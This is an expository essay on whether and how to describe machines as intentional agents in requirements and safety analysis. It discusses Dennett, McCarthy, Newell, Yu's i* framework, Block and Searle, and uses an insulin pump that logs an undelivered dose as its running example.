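# Treating machines as intentional agents in requirements and safety analysis

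## What it means to treat a machine as an intentional agent

Treating a machine as an intentional agent means describing it, and predicting what it will do, in terms of goals, beliefs and choices. People do this daily with ordinary devices, such as the insulin pump worn by a patient with diabetes. A small motor pushes insulin from a reservoir through a thin tube and into the body through a cannula, a short soft tube under the skin. A separate sensor on the body sends a glucose reading every few minutes, and software works out how much insulin to give. The wearer can ask for more before a meal, within limits that a clinician has set.

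Suppose that an insulin pump's cannula slips out and the insulin soaks into the adhesive patch. The motor has turned as far as it should, so the software logs a dose of four units. Nothing in the pump measures insulin under the skin, so the software counts the four units as active and holds back the next dose accordingly, while the wearer's glucose climbs. A nurse sees the display and the wet patch and says, "The pump thinks the dose was delivered." Everyone in the room understands what has gone wrong and what the pump will keep doing until somebody puts in a new cannula and allows for the missing units.

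The nurse has attributed a belief to the pump. Beliefs are about things, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, offers a test for it. Talk of belief counts as intentional because replacing one name for a thing with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false. The lunchtime dose is the dose that soaked into the patch, so if the nurse wiped up the lunchtime dose, she wiped up the dose that soaked into the patch. But although the pump "thinks" the lunchtime dose was delivered, it would be odd to say it "thinks" the dose that soaked into the patch was delivered. Dennett admits that the test is "apparently slapdash" and relies on people agreeing about particular cases, which they mostly do.

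Requirements engineers use the word "intentionality" differently from philosophers. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out and stating what a system should do, for whom and why, before and while people build it. When Yu, Giorgini and colleagues describe the world as having intentionality in *Social Modeling for Requirements Engineering* (2011), they mean that "there are intents and reasons and motivations behind behavior". This is closer to the everyday sense of "intentional", as in an intentional foul. Dennett capitalized his own term to exclude that sense. The engineering and philosophical senses overlap, since a goal is about the state of affairs it aims at. But a philosopher who asks about the pump's intentionality wants to know how a log entry can be about insulin at all, while a requirements engineer wants to know what the pump is for and whose purposes it serves.

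The pump is also an artefact, a thing that people made for a purpose. Its designers' reasons for making it one way rather than another are its design rationale. For instance, they may have capped the single dose because a slip on the keypad could otherwise request ten times the intended insulin. Many of these reasons concern people and organisations outside the pump, such as a wearer who is asleep, a clinic that looks at the data every few months, or a manufacturer that changes the software. Together with the pump, they form a sociotechnical system, one whose working depends on people, organisations and technology. Hazard analysis is the search for states of such a system that can lead to a loss, and for how those states come about. One such state occurs when the software has counted insulin that the body has not received.

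The literature defending talk like the nurse's began with Dennett, who pointed out in 1971 that a chess computer's opponent who can no longer follow its program may still predict its moves by assuming it has information and goals and working out the most reasonable move. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, extended the practice to devices as simple as thermostats and set out when it is legitimate and when it is useful. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed that some computer systems can be described at a level above the program, where an observer needs to know only their knowledge, goals and possible actions. Eric Yu brought the idea into requirements engineering with i* (pronounced "i-star"), a modelling language in which actors with goals depend on one another. He introduced it in his doctoral dissertation, which the University of Toronto's i* page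 dates to 1995. In *Towards an Agent-Oriented Approach for Requirements Engineering in the Digital Era* (2023), Yu names Newell's level and Dennett's stance as his inspirations. He describes the first as meant for artificial agents and the second for understanding humans, but this division is too neat because Dennett introduced his stance with a machine.

### Yu's two claims

Yu's *Agent-Oriented Modeling for the Age of AI* (2024) makes the fullest case for treating machines as intentional agents. It makes two claims. The first, called outside attribution here, is about method. An i* model "attributes intentional properties to an entity regardless of its internal makeup or mechanisms", and so it applies equally to people, machines and combinations of the two, at any size. The second, called embodied reasons here, is that machines qualify for intentionality and agency "because they embody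 design intents and rationales". Following the psychologist Albert Bandura, Yu defines agency as the ability to make choices in order to respond to the environment or control it.

Yu wants requirements work to determine what people do and what machines do, whereas most methods of thinking about agents fix that division in advance. For example, somebody or something has to notice that a dose has failed to arrive. It could be the wearer, who feels unwell, software that watches the glucose curve, or a nurse who reads the data remotely. An analyst who describes people in terms of goals and machines only in terms of processing steps has half decided the matter before comparing the options. Treating both as a single kind of actor, with goals and some freedom in how to reach them, leaves the choice open.

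Embodied reasons also fits Yu's history of modelling. Older methods described a system as a set of processes, and later ones as a set of objects that exchange messages. In both, he observes, the criteria for decisions stayed with the analysts and designers and never appeared in the model. Goal models included them, and i* distributed them among the actors. To say that the pump embodies its designers' reasons is therefore partly to ask the analyst to put those reasons in the model, where the wearer and the clinic can see how a design choice affects them. A cap on the size of a single dose protects someone with clumsy fingers but may frustrate someone who needs a lot of insulin. A drawing of the pump's processing steps would not show why the cap is there.

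Either claim could be true without the other. An observer can attribute beliefs and desires to something that nobody designed. Dennett imagines creatures on a distant planet and argues that an observer with reason to think natural selection had shaped them could predict their behaviour this way. He also writes that people treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of what they are made of or where they came from. Conversely, an object can embody a designer's reasons without being treated as an agent. The thread on the pump's reservoir cap embodies such reasons, perhaps that it should seal tightly and should not fit a container for another drug, but nobody predicts what a screw thread will do by attributing beliefs to it. If embodied reasons were enough for agency, every designed object would be an agent, so some further condition has to distinguish the pump from simpler objects.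 Yu had proposed one much earlier that does not involve designers. In 2001, *Agent Orientation as a Modelling Paradigm* allowed the modeller to attribute intentionality to an entity where doing so is a useful way to describe and analyse it.

The claims can also give different answers about the same machine. Suppose a programming mistake makes the pump deliver slightly too little insulin every night, so that the wearer's glucose settles at 8 millimoles per litre, while the design documents set a target of 6. An observer who knows only the behaviour might well attribute to the pump the goal of holding glucose at 8. She might instead attribute a goal of 6 and a false belief about how much insulin it has given, and many nights of observation may not settle which is right. Under Outside attribution, the design history is irrelevant, and 8 is a good answer if it predicts the pump's behaviour well.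 Under Embodied reasons, the goal is 6 and the pump is failing to meet it. An engineer responsible for safety has to be able to identify that failure, and she cannot do so from the behaviour alone.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a vending machine that behaves the same way in two countries but makes different errors in each. The machine was built in America to accept quarters. It also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock. In the United States, accepting a balboa counts as a mistake. If the machine is shipped to a soft-drink seller in Panama who wants it for local coins, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett writes that the device is a detector of quarters in the first place because of "the shared intention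 of the device's designers, builders, owners, users". Philosophers call this derived intentionality, meaning that the machine's states have meaning only because people with minds gave it to them. Dennett's list is wider than Yu's because it includes owners and users as well as designers, and the Panamanian seller can give the machine a purpose that its designers never considered. If intentions determine what counts as an error, the relevant intentions may not be the ones recorded in the design file.

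One way to reconcile outside attribution with embodied reasons is to treat the design rationale as evidence. McCarthy expected the beliefs and goals that an observer ascribes to a program to be close to the structure its designer had in mind, and Dennett says the intentional approach is useful when there is reason to suppose that a thing is well designed for its ends. The analyst would then start with the goal given in the pump's design documents and revise it if the pump's behaviour contradicts it. The conflict seldom troubles people who work with conventional machines in good order, because the documents and the behaviour point to the same goal. But treating the rationale as evidence does not quite fit what Yu wrote. His "because" reads more naturally as a statement of what entitles machines to the attribution than of what makes the attribution likely to succeed. It also does not cover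 the pump that settles at 8, whose design rationale is poor evidence of what it will do tonight but still the right standard for what it ought to do. Engineers need the rationale for both purposes, so when someone cites the designers' intent in support of a goal, it helps to know whether they are using it as evidence or as a standard.

### How much the attribution commits anyone to

People who agree with the nurse may mean quite different things. The least demanding position is that her sentence is only a useful way of speaking, which brings the right fault to mind quickly. McCarthy describes programmers who work like this. They reason in general terms about the information in a program, diagnose the trouble as a false belief, and then look at the details only far enough to find how the machine represents the belief and what caused it. For someone who speaks this way, the choice of the word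 "belief" doesn't matter. Dennett remarks in the 1971 paper that the predictions are the same whether we call the things ascribed to the chess computer beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots".

A stronger position holds that the attribution tracks a real pattern in behaviour. The logged dose appears on the pump's display, reduces the next dose and goes into the report for the clinic. If someone corrects the log, all three change. That regularity exists whether or not a nurse finds it useful, so a person who attributes a belief based on it can be mistaken. Newell takes a position of this kind. He writes that levels of description in computers "really exist, as much as anything exists", and he offers the knowledge level as a hypothesis that could turn out "dead wrong". He also calls it an approximation, with no guarantee of how much of a system's behaviour it will capture. Yu took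 inspiration from Newell but did not adopt this stronger position.

Someone might also hold that the pump really has a mind, and believes that the dose arrived in the same sense that the nurse believes it did not. The usefulness of describing the pump this way does not establish that it has a mind, and a pattern in its behaviour does not obviously establish it either. John Searle and Jerry Fodor, two of the philosophers Dennett argues against in the 1988 paper, deny outright that artefacts have beliefs in this sense. On their view, artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett rejects their contrast between machines and people by denying that people have a deeper, underived kind, not by claiming that the vending machine has it too.

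The engineering texts claim only that it is useful to describe machines as intentional agents, and they are fairly explicit about this. Yu's 2001 paper *Agent-Oriented Modelling* notes that something the modeller treats as an agent may end up as software that contains no representation of goals. It gives the example of a patient monitored remotely at home. The patient, the healthcare provider and the monitoring equipment all appear as actors in one diagram, and Yu calls their internal construction irrelevant at that level. For programmers who build software agents, goals and beliefs may be data structures that produce the behaviour, whereas the modeller uses them to describe it. In 2011, Yu and colleagues say that they adopt intentionality "for pragmatic reasons, rather than as a philosophical position", and set aside the debate over whether any given actor is truly intentional. They also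 concede that an analyst can never be certain that such attributions are valid, even for humans, because nobody has direct access to an actor's mental states.

Some of the vocabulary sounds stronger than the claims it expresses. Actors in i* are "autonomous" and pursue their "strategic self-interest", terms that fit a machine such as a pump poorly if taken literally. Yu's 2024 paper explains in a footnote that autonomy is a property of the abstract actor in the model, whatever fills that role, and the paper on software and the world calls rational self-interest a convenient idealisation. The claim about embodied reasons doesn't attribute a mind to the machine either, because the reasons are the designers' own.

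This modest commitment suits an analyst who is comparing designs for a pump that does not exist yet. It gives less support to someone who has to predict what an existing pump will do. If the nurse warns the wearer to expect a small dose at four o'clock because the pump thinks the last one arrived, she is relying on the software to subtract earlier doses. With a pump that does not subtract them, the wearer would understand her just as easily, but the warning would be wrong.

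## Ascribing beliefs and goals without looking inside

When the nurse warns the wearer to expect a small dose at four o'clock, she makes a prediction that can turn out wrong. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the method behind such predictions the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, without needing to know how it works. She works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act rationally on them.

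The rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the thing's interests and that its experience so far has made available. The pump's experience consists of the turns of its motor, the keys the wearer presses and the readings from the glucose sensor. From these it could learn that the motor turned far enough for four units and that the wearer's glucose is rising, but not that there is a wet patch. Attributing a false belief requires a special account of how it arose, and Dennett expects that account to consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that he is sitting in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The pump's mistake has a similar history, since the motor did turn, and on nearly every other day a turning motor has meant insulin under the skin.

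With people, the observer starts from desires that nearly everyone has, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the person believes will help secure them. A pump has none of these desires, so its observer has to start from its purpose of keeping glucose near a target, which she normally learns from the manufacturer. For machines, then, the procedure tends to rely on information from the designers, even if the observer never opens the case.

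The assumption of rationality needs the most care. The observer first assumes that the thing believes everything that follows from its beliefs, then lowers her estimate where its performance falls short. A perfectly rational agent that had logged four units and then registered three hours of climbing glucose would suspect the cannula, so a newcomer applying this procedure to the pump might well predict an alarm. The nurse predicts a small dose because she has seen these pumps before and knows that this one never uses the glucose curve to check its own log. Her remark about what the pump thinks is accurate because she has learned which inferences this pump fails to make, even though it sounds as if it came from outside observation and common sense alone.

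Even when the method works, it seldom predicts a single action. In chess, it narrows many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. An observer can't use it to predict which shares a trader will buy, but may be able to predict that he won't buy utilities today. Dennett counts this coarseness as a strength, because an observer can make such predictions without knowing the details and can chain several of them together.

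### Three stances on one chess program

The intentional stance is one of three ways of predicting a system's behavior. Dennett compared them in 1971 using the example of someone playing chess against a computer who wants to know whether it will take her knight.

She could predict the machine's next move from the physical stance by finding the physical state of every component and using the laws of nature to trace the electrical effects of her last move through the machine until it prints a reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for a person to calculate. From the design stance, she would ignore the physics and follow the program's instructions by hand, assuming the machine works as designed. She could do this at several levels of detail, treating the machine as made of transistors and switches, of multipliers and dividers, or of parts that generate strategies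 and parts that test their consequences. From the intentional stance, she would ask what the best move would be for a player with the machine's goals and information. If the machine would lose a rook a few moves after taking the knight, she would predict that it will not take the knight.

Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds an assumption each time. The design stance assumes that nothing has broken. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so a weakness in the program can make its prediction wrong even when every part works. Where the stances disagree, the physical prediction takes precedence over the design prediction, and the design prediction over the intentional one. People can take different stances toward the same machine without contradiction. In Dennett's example, the machine's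 opponent uses the intentional stance, the person redesigning its program uses the design stance, and the repairman uses the physical stance.

Dennett also thought that the best chess programs of 1971 had grown too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. McCarthy, who knew how such programs worked, replied that Dennett had credited them with too much. He said their beliefs were almost always about particular positions and that they had almost no general beliefs about chess. No program of the time could represent the thought that Black had a weak pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. An opponent who ascribed that thought to a program would expect a sustained campaign against the pawn, which might never come. Both men favoured ascribing beliefs to chess programs, but they disagreed about which ones, and that choice affected how well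 an opponent could predict a program's play.

### McCarthy's tests

McCarthy therefore focused on when someone may ascribe a particular belief to a particular machine. He considered an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or helps them repair or improve it.

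McCarthy's thermostat example shows that ascribing beliefs to a machine can be legitimate without being very useful. The thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gives it one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. It doesn't need the concept of "too cold" either, because those words belong to the observer's language. McCarthy thought these ascriptions were legitimate, and admitted that he insisted on them partly to provoke people who considered them sloppy. But he didn't think they were much use for studying thermostats, which anyone can understand without them.

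McCarthy remarked that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for things whose structure is very incompletely known. An engineer can check every ascription to a thermostat against its mechanism, and so hardly needs any. McCarthy also counts computer operating systems as machines of known structure, but the person who has to repair one may know little of that structure. His example is the time-sharing system, a large program that shared one computer's time among many users. Such systems stayed in service for years, and the people who corrected them often hadn't written them. Suppose a user complains that the system won't run his job. The system may believe that he doesn't want to run, has just run, has used up his quota, or needs something unavailable. A maintainer can often test these possibilities with surprisingly little knowledge of the code.

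The method can also miss the fault. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he considered two explanations: the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold upstairs, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was true. A stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water, and nothing in the system registered the failure. The insulin pump likewise does not detect that its cannula has slipped out. Unlike the heating system, however, it keeps a record of what it has delivered, so the missing information gives it a false belief. Describing the heating system in terms of belief did not find the stuck valve, but it did suggest an improvement to the design. McCarthy concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded.

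McCarthy also expressed the idea in logic. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a thermostat, an engineer can define B by matching each state of the device to one of the three sentences. McCarthy doubted that any single definition could cover every machine in every setting, so he proposed a condition on definitions, β(W, M, B), which holds when B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. A good notion gives the machine the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true.

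His criteria for a good B resemble Dennett's assumption of rationality, split into parts. The beliefs should include some of their own obvious consequences, change sensibly as new information arrives, and be as consistent as possible. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If it makes assertions, it should believe them unless the observer also ascribes to it a reason to lie. The ascription should also be economical. If the beliefs B₁ ascribes are a proper subset of those B₂ ascribes, and B₁ accounts for every state change and output that B₂ does, B₁ is better. This rule ascribes no beliefs to a stone that never changes or does anything.

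McCarthy's definition does not rely strictly on outside observation, because B depends on the machine's internal state. He included the internal state because a belief may never show in behaviour if something else prevents it, as when politeness stops someone from saying that he finds you thick-headed. Similarly, a pump that calculates a need for six units but stops at a four-unit cap delivers the same dose as one that calculates a need for four. Someone who watches only the insulin cannot tell the pumps apart, although they will behave differently as soon as a clinician raises the cap.

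He expected rival ascriptions to be rare for systems of practical interest. He compared the problem to breaking a cipher, where a long message almost never has several plausible solutions but a very short one may. By that reasoning, rival ascriptions are more likely for simple machines, because they do so little. For example, at least two ascriptions fit the pump that settles at 8 millimoles per litre instead of 6.

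### Newell's knowledge level

Newell came to a similar view from computer engineering. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to programs. Each level has its own material, such as voltages, bits or symbols, and its own laws of behaviour. Newell added a level above programs. Its material is knowledge, and the system at that level is an agent with a body that can act, a store of knowledge and a set of goals.

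A single law, the principle of rationality, governs what the agent does. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Selecting an action here means adding it to a set of candidates, so if two actions would both reach the goal, the agent selects both, and the principle alone does not determine which one it takes. The principle also does not require the best action, whereas Dennett's chess player assumes that the machine will find something close to the best move. Physical obstacles affect what the agent selects only if the agent knows about them. A pump that does not know its cannula has come out will therefore keep selecting "deliver insulin" to lower glucose.

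An agent described at the knowledge level has almost no internal structure, whereas at every other level a computer's behaviour depends on how its parts fit together. Newell called this absence of structure a surprise. Because of it, an observer does not need to know how the agent stores its knowledge. It also makes the level usable before a machine exists, since Newell regarded knowledge as a specification of what the program's data structures should be able to do.

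The actor in i* comes directly from Newell's agent. Yu credits Newell with the concept and describes it as a specification for building artificial agents and a way to reason about their behaviour apart from the software that produces it. When several actions would reach the goal, the principle of rationality does not determine which one the agent takes, and this is where an i* actor is free to choose. Newell's levels describe only the computer, so they do not include a clinic, wearer or manufacturer. Yu added dependencies between actors, so an i* actor relies on others and can be harmed when they fail to deliver what it needs.

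### The lectern

If anything that behaves predictably can count as rational, it is hard to see what doesn't. Dennett raised this objection himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, so treating the lectern as one predicts its behaviour correctly every time.

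Dennett answers that treating the lectern as an agent adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs and desires afterwards to match. The intentional stance is, however, often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do. McCarthy's rule of economy also rules out ascribing beliefs to the lectern, as it does for the stone.

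If belief depends on whether an observer needs the intentional stance, then a thermostat might have beliefs for its owner but not for the engineer who can predict it from its parts. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the problem to people by imagining Martians who could predict human beings particle by particle. By the same reasoning, people would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view, which would be an odd conclusion.

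Dennett replies that the Martians would have missed a pattern that is really there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what all of these have in common. Observers choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

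Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say what makes a pattern real. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that shows five black bars. Sending the picture by listing every dot takes 900 bits. But if the bars are perfect except for nine stray dots, the sender can describe the bars briefly and then list the exceptions. Giving the position of each stray dot takes ten bits, so the exceptions take about 90 bits and the whole message is far shorter than the full list. If the colour of every dot is random, no method of description will on average be shorter than the list. On this account, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

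He then moves to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. Mathematicians have proved that a suitable arrangement of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, and so could play chess. Such an arrangement would need something like ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its next move perfectly by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of ticks. She could also work out White's best move in her head almost at once, with some risk of error. The intentional description is valuable here because it saves an enormous amount of calculation, not because it makes up for missing knowledge of the physics, which everyone in this example knows completely.

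On its own, though, the criterion in *Real Patterns* does not exclude the lectern. "It believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there" is much shorter than a record of the lectern's position at every moment of the afternoon, so it counts as describing a real pattern. It is still a poor description, because "it stays where it is" is shorter and predicts just as much. A description therefore needs to be compared with its best rival, as in McCarthy's rule, and not only with the raw list.

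In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett asks whether talk of goals unites cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and he thinks no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food unites them, so the ascription is justified. A simple thermostat would do badly by this standard, since one account of its switch covers everything it does. So would a single pump, because the line of code that subtracts logged insulin from the next dose explains the small dose at four o'clock. The case for ascribing beliefs is stronger when the nurse looks after patients with pumps from six manufacturers. The code and the motors differ, but "it thinks the dose was delivered" describes what the six have in common. McCarthy likewise said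 that thermostats' beliefs vary less from model to model than their mechanisms do.

Millhouse (2021) instead applies the demand for simplicity to the interpretation that links a physical system to a pattern. On his criterion, the system really instantiates the pattern when a short program can compute that interpretation. An interpretation that needs a long list of special cases would then count against the pattern, even if the resulting pattern looks neat.

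The triviality objection applies to the engineering use of intentional language as well as to the claim that machines have minds, and engineers may be less able to answer it. Dennett's reply relies on successful predictions, but an analyst who models a pump as an actor before it is built has no behaviour to predict. She can assign a goal to the battery, the adhesive patch or the packaging, and nothing will contradict her. She could instead adapt a test from McCarthy, who says that an ascription conveys information only if it distinguishes the machine's state from other states it might have been in, or the machine from other machines. By analogy, a goal in a requirements model should distinguish one possible design from another. If deleting the patch's "desire to stick" would not change how anyone judges the design options, the model is better without it.

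These replies leave a further difficulty. Dennett imagines two people who interpret the behaviour of a third, Ella, differently. Each tolerates some errors, and both predict her well over the years, but they still disagree about important cases. He holds that both may have found real patterns, and that there may be no deeper fact that settles which beliefs are truly hers. He says the same of machines: two observers may agree exactly about what a device will do and disagree about which of its actions are mistakes. An engineer deciding whether to recall the pump that settles at 8 still has to judge whether that behaviour is a mistake.

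### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that carries on a typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have imagined and stored every sensible conversation of, say, an hour's length. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and prints the next line. An observer who treated the machine as a rational conversationalist would predict its replies very well. Block thought that it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

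Block's argument directly contradicts Dennett's strongest claim, that to be a believer is simply to be a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in abundance. If Block is right, whether a system is a believer also depends on how it produces its behaviour.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge has a thousand sensible things to say at each turn. Even if the machine needs only one answer to each, after thirty turns it must cover 10⁹⁰ different histories, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett similarly argues that a slight increase in what a real system must do tends to multiply its internal complexity, so anything that copes as flexibly as a person must have some compact and extendable way of representing the world. On this view, rich and successful behaviour is good evidence of a suitable internal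 structure, even though the observer hasn't looked inside.

That reply works for inferences about a machine someone has actually encountered, but it does not defend the definition. Block's machine only had to be conceivable, and a definition of belief should give the right answer about conceivable cases too. His objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that having a mind is just being predictable from the intentional stance.

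It weakens the engineering claim much less, as small lookup tables show. Chess programs use tables that record whether each position with seven or fewer pieces is a win, a loss or a draw. In those positions the program does not need to search ahead, and an opponent who expects it to preserve a winning position will always be right. The intentional stance works as well on a table as on anything else, within the range the table covers.

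Predictions based on an attributed goal can fail outside that range. Suppose a pump looks up its correction doses in a table that runs from 4 to 20 millimoles per litre, and the sensor reports 23. An observer who thinks the pump's goal is to lower glucose will expect a larger dose than at 20, but the pump may repeat the last entry in the table or give nothing. She could have predicted its doses accurately for months between 4 and 20 without learning this. To rely on an attributed goal under new conditions, she needs some information about the mechanism, or at least a trial under those conditions. Block's objection therefore matters even to engineers who have no interest in whether pumps have minds.

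### Original and as-if intentionality

John Searle's objection concerns whether the ascribed states are real, a more basic issue than the method of prediction. A person who says "I'm thirsty" reports a state that she is really in, which Searle calls intrinsic intentionality (other philosophers say "original"). Someone who says that the lawn is thirsty means that it needs water, and speaks as if it had a desire. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality and insists that it isn't a kind of intentionality at all. If it were, he argues, everything would have a mind, because anything can be described as having a goal. Water running downhill, for example, can be described as trying to reach the bottom by the easiest route. Dennett quotes an electrician who described lightning this way, explaining that it always wants to find the best way to ground.

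In 1980 Searle objected to McCarthy's thermostat example. He argued that the study of mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that attributes beliefs to both loses the distinction it was meant to explain.

Dennett replies that the distinction is one of degree, and he argues for this by gradually improving the thermostat. The simple device has so little contact with the world that its "beliefs" are hardly about heat. Without any internal change, it could regulate the water in a tank if connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if connected differently. Dennett then adds an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also has it choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition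 leaves fewer other jobs that the same interior could do, until it is hard to imagine its states being about anything except the heating of that room. Dennett finds no point in this series at which real belief begins, and he places human beings further along it.

Dennett's series of improved thermostats shows how the content of a machine's states can become more specific. An insulin pump that measured insulin under the skin and checked its log against the glucose curve would have a state that is more clearly about delivered insulin than a count of motor turns is. But Searle can accept every step in the series and still say that the improved thermostat only behaves as if it had beliefs. The series shows that there is no sharp line between real and as-if belief in the machine's behaviour or its connections with the world, but Searle never claimed the line was there. He thinks it depends on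 the causal powers of brains. Dennett also replies that human intentionality is no more original than a vending machine's, but that is a general theory of mind, and someone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept the reply.

Requirements engineers do not need to take a side in this argument. Yu describes the i* actor as an external characterisation, independent of how the thing is built, and as-if intentionality is enough for that. Searle could even accept that a pump embodies its designers' reasons, since he thinks any meaning an artefact has comes from people, but he would deny that this makes the pump an agent. His denial does not affect what dose the pump delivers, but it matters when someone uses the word "agent" to settle who made a decision or who should answer for it.

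## How an artefact carries its designers' reasons

Yu justifies treating machines as agents by saying that they embody their designers' reasons. For a pump, this has to mean more than that people had reasons for making it as they did, which nobody would dispute. How much more it can mean depends on what happens to a reason between the design meeting and the working pump. The upper limit on a single dose is a good example.

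### From a need to a line of code

Suppose an insulin pump manufacturer hears of wearers who meant to ask for 2.5 units, missed the decimal point and asked for 25. To protect wearers from such slips, the designers adopt the goal that no single keypad error should deliver a dangerous dose. The pump could ask the wearer to confirm every large dose, but people who see the same question every day soon press "yes" without reading it. It could compare each request with the wearer's usual doses, but a new wearer has none. The designers settle on a fixed limit of ten units, which a clinician can change. A programmer writes an instruction that compares each request with the stored limit and delivers whichever is smaller, so a wearer who asks for 25 units now gets ten.

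An engineer who read the pump's program would find the number ten and the comparison, but not the missed decimal point, the rejected options or the argument for ten units over twelve. She could guess that somebody wanted to prevent large doses, but the program would contain the same instruction if the motor lost accuracy above ten units or a regulator had insisted on a limit. The reason matters when the manufacturer replaces the keypad with a dial that rules out tenfold errors. A limit meant to catch those errors can then be removed, but one set because of the motor has to stay. To learn the reason, the engineer needs the design file or somebody who remembers the meeting, and even these may not help much. Fumagalli, Ferrario and Guizzardi (2024), in *A Teleological Approach to Information Systems Design*, observe that the functions of information systems are often obscure to their designers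 as well as to their users.

If so much of the reason stays outside the pump, in what sense does the pump embody it? Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, writing in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), answer a similar question about values such as safety. They say an artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and the properties they gave it can help to achieve the value in suitable circumstances. They distinguish this embodied value from the value the designers intended and the value users actually get. Their example is a pacemaker so badly designed that it is more likely to kill than to save, which we would have no reason to admire even if we admired what its designers were trying to do.

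The same distinctions apply to the reason behind the dose limit. If the programmer wrote the comparison the wrong way round, so that the pump delivers the larger of the two numbers, the designers intended protection but the pump does not embody it. If the comparison works, but a wearer annoyed by the limit routinely enters big doses in two halves without checking them, the pump embodies a protection that she no longer gets.

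One of the two conditions for embodiment concerns what people designed the thing for, so nobody can establish embodiment by examining the thing alone. Van de Poel and Kroes discuss a story about the Long Island parkways that the political theorist Langdon Winner told in 1980. In it, the city builder Robert Moses made the overpasses too low for buses to keep Black people, few of whom owned cars, away from the beaches. Other scholars doubt that Moses had this motive and that the overpasses kept public transport out. Van de Poel and Kroes accept the story for the sake of argument and conclude that the overpasses embody racism, although their function was only to carry one road over another. Measuring an overpass shows which vehicles fit under it, but finding out whether it embodies Moses's racism requires historical evidence about his motive, because the clearance is the same either way.

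### Two design stances

In Dennett's design stance, an observer predicts a thing's behaviour by assuming that it works as designed. It is not clear whether this involves a designer at all, although the stance looks like the natural way to use a designer's reasons. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, find support for both answers in Dennett's writing. Dennett argues at length that a designer's intentions do not settle what an artefact is for, since someone can buy an old iron to prop a door open or use a mainframe computer to anchor a boat. Yet he also describes reverse engineering as working out what reasons the original engineers had, and he writes of "Mother Nature" as the designer of living things.

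Vermaas and his co-authors propose replacing the design stance with two stances. In the teleological design stance, an observer assigns a purpose to a thing and functions to its parts according to her own goals or values, and assumes nothing about anyone else's. In the intentional designer stance, she assumes that someone else assigned the purpose and functions, and treats that person as a rational agent with beliefs and goals.

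Engineers use "function" both for what a thing does and for what its designers meant it to do. After an explosion in a gas tank, investigators may report that an electrical switch functioned as a detonator, without suggesting that anyone designed it to set off gas. When they say that the function of a buzzer is to make a sound, they mean that its designers intended it to do so. Archaeologists need to consider the makers' intentions and beliefs when a thing seems well suited to a purpose that its makers may never have had. Certain Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and would work as electric cells, so an observer who asks only what they would be good for may conclude that they were batteries. Observers have to consider the makers' beliefs to reach the rival explanation, which is that the vessels held sacred scrolls and the makers believed the metals would protect the scrolls against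 divine terror.

The two stances can also give different predictions about the dose limit. Suppose a wearer asks for ten units and, two minutes later, asks for ten more. An observer who thinks the limit is meant to prevent large doses, and assumes it suits that purpose, will expect the pump to withhold the second ten. An observer who knows that the designers were worried about missed decimal points will expect the pump to deliver both. Making two separate requests is not a keying error, so the designers had no reason to write an instruction that adds them together. Knowing the designers' reason improves the prediction here because that reason was narrower than the purpose an outsider would naturally assign.

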